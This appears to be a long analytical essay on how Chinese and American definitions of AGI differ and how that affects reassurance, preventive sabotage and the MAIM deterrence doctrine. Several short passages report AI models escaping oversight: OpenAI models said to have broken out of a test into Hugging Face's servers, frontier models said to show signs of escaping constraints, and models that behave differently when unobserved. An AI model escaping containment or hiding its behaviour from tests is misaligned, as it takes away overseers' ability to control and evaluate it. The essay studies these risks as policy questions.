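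*China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, dates the change differently from Qian. It interprets research under the 2017 plan as already moving toward general AI. It covers work at some 30 organizations, including studies of the brain and of brain-computer links. Both readings could be right if officials in 2017 had modest aims while the scientists they funded were more ambitious.

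The 2026 wording does not show how much China's top leaders care about AGI. The instruction to "explore" AGI is mild, and the Plan's executive summary does not mention it. The embodied idea of AGI has at least reached these leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, with Xi in the chair. For Zheng, AGI means machines that sense their physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The briefing shows which scientist the leaders chose to hear, but what they concluded is unknown.

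Stokes reaches a similar judgment. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and finds a messy mix of all of them. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is still far from the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

Official writing on AI also tends to present it as an instrument of production. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), published in a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (杨, 2026) warns that treating AI as a kind of being could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang also expects AI to move from cyberspace into the physical world. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which excerpts an interview by a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes AGI itself as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and could be widely used.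 He reserves his alarm for superintelligence, which he regards as a life-like entity with its own consciousness and goals. Zeng's usage places the danger point after AGI, so a country that shared it could announce AGI as good news.

### Automated research under another name

Some Chinese laboratories are working on what Americans would call recursive self-improvement without using the phrase. Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

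The institute presented its research as work on "agentic" capability and tied it to the state's targets for spreading AI through the economy. Qian doubts that either organization was hiding anything. A company that wants cheaper software has reason to automate coding whatever its managers believe about AGI, and a state laboratory has reason to describe its work in the language of current policy.

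Qian probably overstates the case slightly in adding that, by most technical readings, both were attempting recursive self-improvement. MiniMax's figure doesn't show who chose the experiments, and finding network designs automatically is one step in a long process. Neither example meets the strict definition, under which AI carries out the entire research cycle without people. Still, they show that searching Chinese documents for "AGI" or "self-improvement" would miss relevant work.

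By November 2026 Chinese companies were speaking more openly. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. He has the impression that these companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which fits Zeng's separation of the two.

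### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about AI that many foreign readers had not expected from it. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

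According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, since 爆发 can describe any sudden surge. On that reading, the author may have meant only that AI is improving very quickly.

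The context favors the stronger reading. The same sentence is about models that escape their constraints, and an earlier passage describes advanced agents that keep evolving on their own and whose limits established assessment methods can hardly predict. But the survival warning is one sentence in a long article, most of which concerns faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, poor countries' lack of computing power, and American export controls. Qing Yuan does not say how to recognize an intelligence explosion, and calls for better international governance but not for a slowdown. If the article implies a danger point, it is loss of control anywhere in the world.

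A similar theme had already appeared on *Qiushi*'s website. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the site ran a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"). Zhong Yan reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, and blamed the American preference for letting the market lead. A Chinese official who had read both pieces could reasonably think the danger was likely to begin in California.

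### Disagreement inside each country

Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people most to be feared are those who hold the 'deadly weapon'"; 于, 2026) appeared in the *Beijing Youth Daily* eight weeks before the *Qiushi* article. Yu thinks the fear of an AI apocalypse is largely Western and that the danger comes from the people who control AI. Yu attributes Chinese optimism to a state strong enough to correct those people. This view is closer to the fear of a decisive military edge than to the fear of a machine with its own goals.

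Other Chinese writers consider the AGI debate a distraction. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, would rather spread useful AI to everyone, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei prefers to focus on practical problems. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, favors specialized systems with tangible returns over speculative breakthroughs. Tang Shiqi (唐, 2026), a dean at Peking University, takes a different position in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of the age on AI"). Tang believes AI already surpasses the best human brain in logic but still lacks intuition and creativity, a level of ability that an AI company in California might well call AGI.

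Chinese laboratories also disagree about the route. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and coding, natural language, and combining different kinds of input, and has shown no clear interest in robots. Z.ai, whose chief described the embodied loop, also treats coding agents as central. Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for everything else. On the American side, Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models.

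Americans argue mostly about whether there is a danger at all. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above ten percent. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is roughly Yu's view, though Yu has different culprits in mind. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* places the danger before the point at which any model would be called AGI. The researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that tests no longer reveal how they would behave unobserved. Present models may learn inefficiently and forget easily, but on this view those weaknesses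 hardly limit the risk.

Scientists from both countries have also jointly warned of dangers from AI. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua met Western colleagues in London, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and signed a joint statement on cyberattack and the misuse of biology. They forecast that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, according to a summary by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026), *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). Yao regards robots as crucial on the way to AGI, yet he signed a warning about software that needs no body. A scientist's idea of AGI is therefore a poor guide to what that scientist considers dangerous, and the same is probably true of governments.

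### Two sincere statements

Suppose a Chinese official tells an American counterpart, in a closed meeting, that China is at least ten years from AGI. The official has consulted scientists who think like Zhang Bo, and is honestly reporting that no Chinese machine is close to learning from the physical world as a person does. The interpreter correctly translates 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence". The American, who accepts the laboratories' theory, takes this to mean that Chinese AI research will depend on human researchers for another ten years.

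Two years later, American intelligence finds a Shanghai laboratory whose models design and train their successors with almost no human help. The American concludes that the official lied. The official is baffled, because the system has no body and could not carry a cup of water across a room.

The American's statement can also fail to reassure. Suppose the American says that the United States is also far from AGI, meaning AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, as the congressional commission puts it. A Chinese listener who uses the term as Zeng does will hear that American AI is still far from being a tool of roughly human ability. Anyone who has used the products on sale would find this hard to believe, and the listener may suspect that the Americans are concealing something. If the listener instead shares Qing Yuan's fear of an AI that develops its own goals during an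 intelligence explosion, the statement does not address that fear.

Using the word "far" assumes that AI advances along a single path. Yang Qingfeng, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, disputes this in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025). Yang compares the development of AI to a rock with fissures that have not yet fully broken, one of them between AI as a tool and AI as an agent. An official who held this view could honestly estimate how many years remain before Chinese AI matches people at most tasks, but have no idea how long it would remain a tool.

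## Why does a statement of distance fail to reassure when thresholds differ?

A state can fully believe its rival's statement of distance from AGI and still have reason to attack, as the following simple model shows. The model's numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

### A worked example

State A is developing advanced AI, and state B must decide whether to sabotage the program. B would lose 10 units by sabotaging it, counting the effort, the diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation, and 100 units if A reached B's danger point. B's warning time is six months, so if A is less than six months from that point, B must act now or lose its chance. In this simplified example, sabotage ordered today always works, and B makes this choice only once.

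Let p be the chance that A is within B's warning time. If B holds back, it loses 100p on average. If it sabotages A, it loses 10 for certain. B therefore chooses sabotage if p exceeds 10/100, or 10 percent. This tolerance is the loss from sabotage divided by the loss that sabotage prevents.

A now says, truthfully, that it is 24 months from AGI as A defines it, and B believes this. If B's danger point were the same as A's threshold, B could safely wait. But B thinks its danger point comes 0 to 30 months earlier, with every gap in that range equally likely. If the gap is 5 months, A is 19 months from the danger point and B has time. If the gap is 20 months, A is only 4 months away. B has to act now if the gap is 18 months or more, which covers 12 of the 30 months. So p is 12/30, or 40 percent. This is four times B's tolerance, so B attacks.

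When the stated distance D is between 6 and 36 months, p equals (36 − D)/30. It falls to 10 percent when D is 33, so A must be 33 months away to reassure B. If they shared a threshold, just over 6 months would have been enough.

The average gap is 15 months, which would put A nine months from B's danger point, outside the warning time. If B knew the gap was exactly 15 months, it would not attack. It attacks because the gap might be much larger, and with a tolerance of 10 percent it has to plan for that.

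B may be unsure of its own danger point because it knows exactly what it fears but not how that relates to A's definition, or because it has never settled on a criterion, perhaps on purpose. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that people will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became decisive, and that uncertainty about when to act increases the pressure to strike early. If so, a clearer statement from A would remove only part of B's doubt.

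### When A's threshold misses the danger

In this example, A comes closer to B's danger point as it approaches its own threshold, so a large enough distance from that threshold reassures B. In other cases, A could reach B's danger point without getting any closer to its own threshold. Suppose A defines AGI as a machine that learns by acting in the physical world, as some prominent Chinese scientists do, while B fears a cyberweapon that could disable its power grid. A could build the cyberweapon without making any progress on robots.

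Suppose B sees a 20 percent chance that A is within six months of such a cyberweapon, whatever the state of A's robots. That risk alone is twice what B tolerates. A could say that its robots were 33 months or 20 years from AGI, or that it had canceled them, and B would still attack. A statement of distance can reduce only the risk that depends on what it measures. If B instead put the chance of a cyberweapon at 5 percent, and thought this risk was independent of the risk from the robots, A could reassure it by stating a distance of about 34 and a half months.

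The same problem arises if B cares about the gap between the two programs, which can widen while A gets no closer to its own threshold.

### What happens under other assumptions

Each row of this table changes one feature of the original example.

| Change to the example | Distance that reassures B |
|---|---|
| None | 33 months |
| Both states use the same threshold | Just over 6 months |
| B's danger point is exactly 15 months earlier, and B knows it | Just over 21 months |
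| B's danger point may be up to 15 months earlier or 15 months later | 18 months |
| Sabotage works half the time | 30 months |
| The loss is 20 instead of 100 | 21 months |
| There is also a 20 percent chance of danger that A's threshold misses | No distance is enough |
| Sabotage costs more than the loss it prevents | Any distance, because B never attacks |

Two conclusions hold up fairly well. Whenever B would consider sabotage worthwhile and thinks its danger point might come before A's threshold, A has to be further from that threshold to reassure B than if the two points were the same. If A's threshold misses enough of what B fears, A can't make up for that by stating a greater distance.

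The conclusion that B attacks at 24 months is much less robust. B would hold off if sabotage worked less than a quarter of the time, or if the loss were below 25. The conclusion depends less on whether B can still act after A has crossed the danger point. There is a 20 percent chance that the gap exceeds 24 months, in which case A has already crossed and sabotage might fail. But there is another 20 percent chance that A has yet to cross and is within six months of doing so. Sabotage in those cases alone saves B an expected 20 units, more than the 10 B gives up by attacking.

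The least realistic assumption is that B chooses only once. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear program over time but sees it imperfectly. Without a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Luck affects when the program advances and when the watcher finds out, so the rival sometimes gets the bomb by surprise, and the watcher may sometimes fight a "mistaken" preventive war. If B can look again next month, it has some reason to wait, and the one-off model exaggerates the pressure to attack at once. But waiting helps B only if it learns something about its own danger point, and B won't learn much about cyberweapons from monthly reports on A's robots.

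### False reassurance and charges of deceit

In the worked example, B knows that the thresholds may differ. If it did not, it would hear "24 months" and relax. If the thresholds were in fact 20 months apart, A would cross B's danger point four months later, while still 20 months from its own threshold. B would have missed its last chance to act because a true statement had reassured it.

False reassurance benefits A for a while, because B leaves it alone. But when B finds out what A has built, it concludes that A lied, like the American in the example of the Shanghai laboratory. A honestly replies that the system is not AGI, but a liar would say the same, so B can't easily tell a misunderstanding from deception.

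B will then discount whatever A says next, including statements about thresholds they share. Suppose B now sees a 20 percent chance that A's statements are worthless and that A's program is already within the warning time. As with the cyberweapon, no stated distance is then enough to reassure B. B would also lose trust when A's program was most alarming and B had the least time to check.

Differing thresholds can also cause false alarm. A company executive might tell investors that AGI is six months away, meaning a system that does routine office work. A foreign government that uses the word for something far more powerful could respond by sabotaging a program it would otherwise have tolerated for years. Disagreement about definitions is safer when it is open, because each government then knows to ask what the other means.

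### Four sources of disagreement

The remedy depends on why the two states disagree. They may mean different things by the same words, hold different beliefs about what causes danger, measure the same thing differently, or each want a definition that favors itself.

A disagreement about words is the easiest to fix. Each government can describe what its systems do instead of naming a stage, and an interpreter can translate that without choosing a term for AGI. But clearer language does not always favor peace. In the worked example, if B learned the exact gap, there would be a 60 percent chance that it could wait and a 40 percent chance that it would become certain it had to attack.

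Agreeing on definitions would not settle disagreements about what causes danger. For example, two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could observe it. Miles Brundage regards speed as a danger in itself, because competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety.

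Evidence might narrow the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage, but governments could not count on having it in time. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives three reasons why two states might estimate their chances in a war differently. Emotion may bias them, one may have information the other lacks, or the question may be so complex that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. Kreps and Brundage can read the same published research, so their disagreement seems to come from complexity, and exchanging secrets would probably not settle it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

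States may also agree about the danger but disagree about how to measure it. Two governments might both fear an AI that does most of the work in a laboratory, but one might measure this by the share of code that AI writes, and the other by the share of research decisions that people no longer make. Common tests would help, provided that each government could be confident the other had submitted its strongest system.

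The hardest disagreements to settle come from conflicting interests. The leading state would like a late threshold so that it can keep working, while its rival would like an early one that makes the leader stop. Each may also prefer a criterion that it knows how to cheat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem for a speculative weapon that could fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Each government would have reason to argue for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

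Patell and Guest expect simpler limits to be easier to agree on. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to determine its location, whereas a weapon that must recognize a first strike has to interpret a confusing situation. Defining AGI is more like the second task. If a government understands the proposed definition but objects to its consequences, neither a glossary nor a better test will satisfy it. It will want something in return for accepting the definition.

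### What a shared definition cannot fix

Even if the two states overcome all of this and agree exactly where the danger point lies, they could still end up fighting. Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so there should usually be a bargain that both sides prefer to it. Imagine two players who can either split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might miss such a bargain.

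One is private information that states have reason to misrepresent. The worked example assumed that B believed A's statement, but in practice B may have good reason not to. If B spared the program of any state that claimed to be 33 months away, a state that was two months away would make the same claim, so B would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, an announcement that a state can make without giving anything up or taking any risk leaves the risk of war unchanged. Patell and Guest are slightly more hopeful. They accept that private diplomatic assurances are easy to give, but think that officials who consistently stress the same goals over time provide some noisy evidence of what a government wants.

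Fearon's historical cases show that a common vocabulary may help little. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Germans understood the warning but discounted it because Russia had reason to give it whether or not it intended to fight.

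Before their war in 1904, Russia expected to defeat Japan easily, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that might have ruined the plan. An AI program may face a similar difficulty, since the records that would prove how far it is from AGI could also help a rival copy the research or choose targets.

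The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when nobody hides anything. Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 unit a year. Each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, which makes the whole future worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 1 in the fighting either way, so it expects to gain 4 by attacking. Next year, A's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent. A will then be able to take 0.9 a year, leaving B 0.1, just enough to keep it from fighting. Even if A gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to B, with 1 coming now and 0.9 from all the later years. That is less than the 4 B expects from war today, so B attacks.

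A would happily promise to take less next year, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's general formula, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's benefits. In this example, the two states agree on every number, and the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

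A shared danger point would therefore protect A only temporarily. B could relax while A was years away from that point. When A came within six months of it, B would face the same choice as before, except that it would now have an accurate date. B would then have to trust A with the power A was about to gain in order to hold back.

Patell and Guest derive a rule for that trust of the same form as the one in the worked example. B holds back only if p ≤ c/V, where c is the cost of preventive conflict and V is what B would lose if A used a decisive advantage against it. Here, p is the chance that a government that is restrained today will have become aggressive by the time it holds that advantage. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, B must be at least 90 percent sure that A's restraint will last. Elections and changes of leadership make it difficult to be that sure, and the experience of holding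 so much power may too. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not reduce this uncertainty.

### How much would the rival really lose?

These results depend on how much power AI would shift. Fearon takes up that question thirty years later in his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence because he wants his argument to hold wherever the threshold lies. He says the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition" and suggests asking what such a system could not do.

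Fearon thinks AGI probably could not guarantee a successful first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. A perfect missile defense would be even harder to build, and an enemy could still smuggle bombs in. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Now they are more like auctions, in which a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

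If he is right, the commitment problem largely disappears between such states. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to only 55, instead of to 80, peace is worth up to 4.15 to B, compared with 4 from fighting, so B has no reason to attack. In the worked example, too, B's tolerance rises as its possible loss shrinks, and it matters less where anyone puts the threshold.

Fearon presents several of his argument's main points as guesses, and he still sees a risk that two states in an intense crisis will fear each other's first strike. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents. A government that sets its danger threshold at the loss of human control over AI can take little comfort from the strength of its nuclear forces.

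Doubt can also hold a state back. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would use one to threaten its survival. If B gives each of these an even chance, the 40 percent in the worked example falls to 10 percent, and A's original statement of 24 months is just enough to reassure B.

Experts who apply these ideas to AI disagree about the overall risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge preventive war unlikely overall. They consider it more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI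 than to prevent one. The attacker would then already have AGI and would be targeting a state that is still behind.

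## Does deterrence need an agreed red line?

Disagreement about the danger point would matter less if states could deter each other without agreeing on where it lies. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can. Several critics of MAIM think the doctrine fails without a clear red line, an action or development that a state says or implies will bring a response. The two sides argue mostly about whether a vague threat would frighten a rival enough, and less about what an already frightened rival would need to know to stay safe.

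### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes the case for clear lines. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. It lists seven conditions for a deterrent threat:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
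3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes the deterring state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes the deterring state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

The United States, for example, tries to deter a large-scale Chinese attack on Taiwan, and the implicit red line is the start of that attack. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, Washington deliberately leaves its response open. China may doubt that American forces would fight, but it knows which action could lead them to.

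Hendrycks has suggested intelligence recursion as the red line for MAIM. He expects a recursion to last months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which a state could react. A rival might tolerate AI that writes software by itself, and then have very little time before the same systems produced a cyberweapon able to disable its nuclear arsenal.

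An earlier line would be open to the salami tactics that Schelling described, because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Suppose AI speeds up a laboratory's work by 20 percent one year, 30 percent the next and 45 percent the year after. A rival that tolerated a 30 percent speedup will struggle to justify an attack at 45 percent. Delaney sees the same problem with hardware. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single increase prompted China to intervene.

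A state can also approach the line without meaning to. Developers who train a model to excel at programming will probably make it better at AI research too. They can't reliably predict how good it will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and they may improve it after testing with further training or better tools. MIRI infers that a red line would have to restrict AI progress quite broadly. Such broad restrictions would take away much of what a state hopes to keep by complying.

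The essay also argues that the plan for monitoring is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect one. MIRI thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and that the rival would resist this as blackmail. The objection somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the plan is circular only if spies would miss the activity in question. Spies can supply a rough first picture, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to supplement espionage later.

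MIRI thinks that even a perfect red line would not make the threat of sabotage strong enough. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. A determined state may carry on if sabotage merely delays a project that could bring it world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least make such a state divert money from research to protection.

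### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made Mutual Assured Destruction effective. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons would very likely survive and its retaliation succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that four of these features are missing for AI (the clear trigger, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

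Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. Their answer addresses part of the list but not the lack of a trigger, since a state that plans to disable a rival's project still has to decide when to act.

Wildeford and Delaney add that governments currently regard training AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous. For MAIM to work, they would have to see a very large training run as something close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to follow strategic realities, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but not necessarily in China and the United States at the same time. If China came to see a training run as aggression while Americans still saw it as commerce, Americans would see China's response as an unprovoked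 attack.

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear too much action more than too little. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent a strike, which gives them a reason to act on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states even if no one had a deterrence doctrine. They want to replace unplanned attacks with an escalation ladder, talks and inspections. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the danger. It doesn't show that announcing the threat would calm anyone, because that depends on how the rival interprets it.

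### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply on red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and would clearly justify disruption. If the recursion moved too fast for a rival to respond, the inspections they propose could support earlier red lines with a wider margin. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

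Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. They list precise lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as three ways to shape a rival's perception of risk. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws, too, often rely on loose words such as "reasonable" and still govern behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile, presumably because people look for gaps in exact rules.

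They make an exception for "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'", which they consider too vague to work. They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and use detailed talks to clarify how each state would respond to particular developments. Early sabotage would be the signal of last resort.

Delaney, who helped write the earlier critique, has since also made the case for ambiguity. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew its incursions would go unpunished. Similarly, uncertainty about when China would start sabotaging American AI might keep the United States from racing at full speed.

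Delaney's estimates give some idea of how much red lines matter. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at 70 percent. If China did expect this, there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The absence of a clear line is one of several reasons for doubting that China would act. If an agreed line raised the chance of delaying attacks to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise only to about 38 percent.

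### Vague responses and vague lines

In most of these examples, the target can stay safe without giving up much. A Russian pilot may not know which incursion would draw fire, but knows that NATO will not shoot at an aircraft that stays over Russia. A government may not know how much damage to the American grid would bring a nuclear response, but it can leave the grid alone. The uncertainty begins after the target has done something it knows to be provocative.

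| Threat | What is uncertain | How the target can stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| American policy on Taiwan | Whether American forces would fight | Do not attack Taiwan |
| NATO's response to Russian aircraft | Which incursion would draw fire | Stay out of NATO airspace |
| Nuclear reply to a cyberattack | How much damage is too much | Leave critical infrastructure alone |
| Sabotage of "AGI" | What the term covers | Perhaps only by giving up advanced AI |
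| Sabotage of an intelligence recursion | How much automation counts | Keep people in charge of research, if the rival can see that they are |

The comparison with law has a different weakness. A court hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable, and its rulings gradually clarify the standard for everyone else. Under MAIM, the state that felt threatened would interpret the standard and carry out the penalty itself, with no appeal.

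A small calculation shows how ambiguity can help and then backfire. The numbers are illustrative. State A can keep a modest AI program worth 40 units to it, or race for an advanced one worth 100. Sabotage would reduce either to nothing. A believes that state B will sabotage a racing program with probability r and a modest one with probability s. A holds back if

40(1 − s) > 100(1 − r)

Suppose B draws a clear line. A is sure that a modest program is safe, and sees a 70 percent chance of sabotage if it races. Given those risks, holding back is worth 40 to A and racing is worth 30, so A holds back. B then makes its threat vaguer. A can no longer calculate how far it can go, and raises its estimate of the risk to a racing program to 80 percent, which reduces the value of racing to 20. If A now sees a 10 percent risk to a modest program, holding back is worth 36, so ambiguity has strengthened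 deterrence. But if A puts that risk above 50 percent, it races. At 60 percent, for example, holding back is worth only 16.

Secrecy matters more than wording in this example. If A could hide its work well enough to halve the original risk to 35 percent, racing would be worth 65. A would then race even if B drew a perfectly clear line and A fully trusted B to respect it.

### When the assurance gives way

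Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that targets treat every concession as a gamble, and that the worse the threatened punishment, the more doubt they will accept about the coercer's promise to spare them if they comply. The calculation above gives the same result. If A thought racing carried a 90 percent risk, it would hold back as long as the risk to a modest program stayed below 75 percent.

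MAIM's defenders could reply that it is meant to deter, and that assurance is a problem for compellence, which means making a state stop or undo something. Pauly agrees that deterrent threats are usually more reassuring than compellent ones, because the coercer has not yet done anything. But *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* treats assurances as necessary for both. MAIM would also be hard to limit to deterrence, because both countries' programs are already growing, and a state that discovered it was over a vague line would have to pull back under pressure.

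American pressure on Japan in 1941 shows how badly uncertainty can backfire in such a case. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and tried to "keep the Japanese guessing" about how much it would cut off, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book. When Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, President Roosevelt responded with two new conditions. Another attempt at a deal failed in November, when he made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked a country they knew was far stronger.

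The case does not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because American demands also kept growing and Japan was already short of oil. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a militaristic government's decision. Still, vagueness probably made the new demands look like evidence that American demands had no limit.

Criminal law offers a simpler parallel. If robbery carried the death penalty, a robber would have little more to lose by killing the victim. A government that suspected its AI program had already crossed a hidden line would likewise have little more to lose by going further.

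Some threats need no separate promise of restraint, because the state making them has no reason to act if the other side complies. The political scientist Kenneth Oye distinguished extortion ("do X, or else I'll do Y") from explanation ("if you do X, I'll have no need to do Y"). The best argument for a loosely defined MAIM is that its threat is of the second kind. Sabotage is expensive and could start a war, so B has little reason to attack a program it considers harmless, and A can work this out without a promise from B.

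That argument is weaker if B would profit from the damage anyway. The United States and China compete for markets and military power as well as for superintelligence, so a coercer may welcome a chance to weaken a rival that has already complied. American controls on chip exports hold back even Chinese laboratories that are far from a recursion. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the United States would sabotage a project because it was dangerous or because it was succeeding.

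One rival also cannot promise restraint on behalf of another. Pauly found that targets worry about "spoilers", parties outside the bargain who can punish them regardless. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. If the United States stopped at China's red line, it could already be past Russia's.

### Sabotage as a message

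Even some skeptics offer some support for the idea that early escalation can mark the line. MIRI agrees that increasingly severe attacks give the target a chance to back down and let the attacker prove its determination. Delaney expects that China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate.

For this to work, the target has to understand the message. MAIM is not supposed to depend on attribution, but a laboratory may blame an unexplained training failure on a software bug. If it suspects sabotage, it may not know which country was responsible or which of its projects provoked the attack. Anonymous sabotage can slow a program, but the owner can hardly learn from it where to stop. The attacker would have to identify itself, at least privately, and explain what it wanted. As Japan's case illustrates, it would then face the problem of persuading a state it was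 already hurting that the harm would end.

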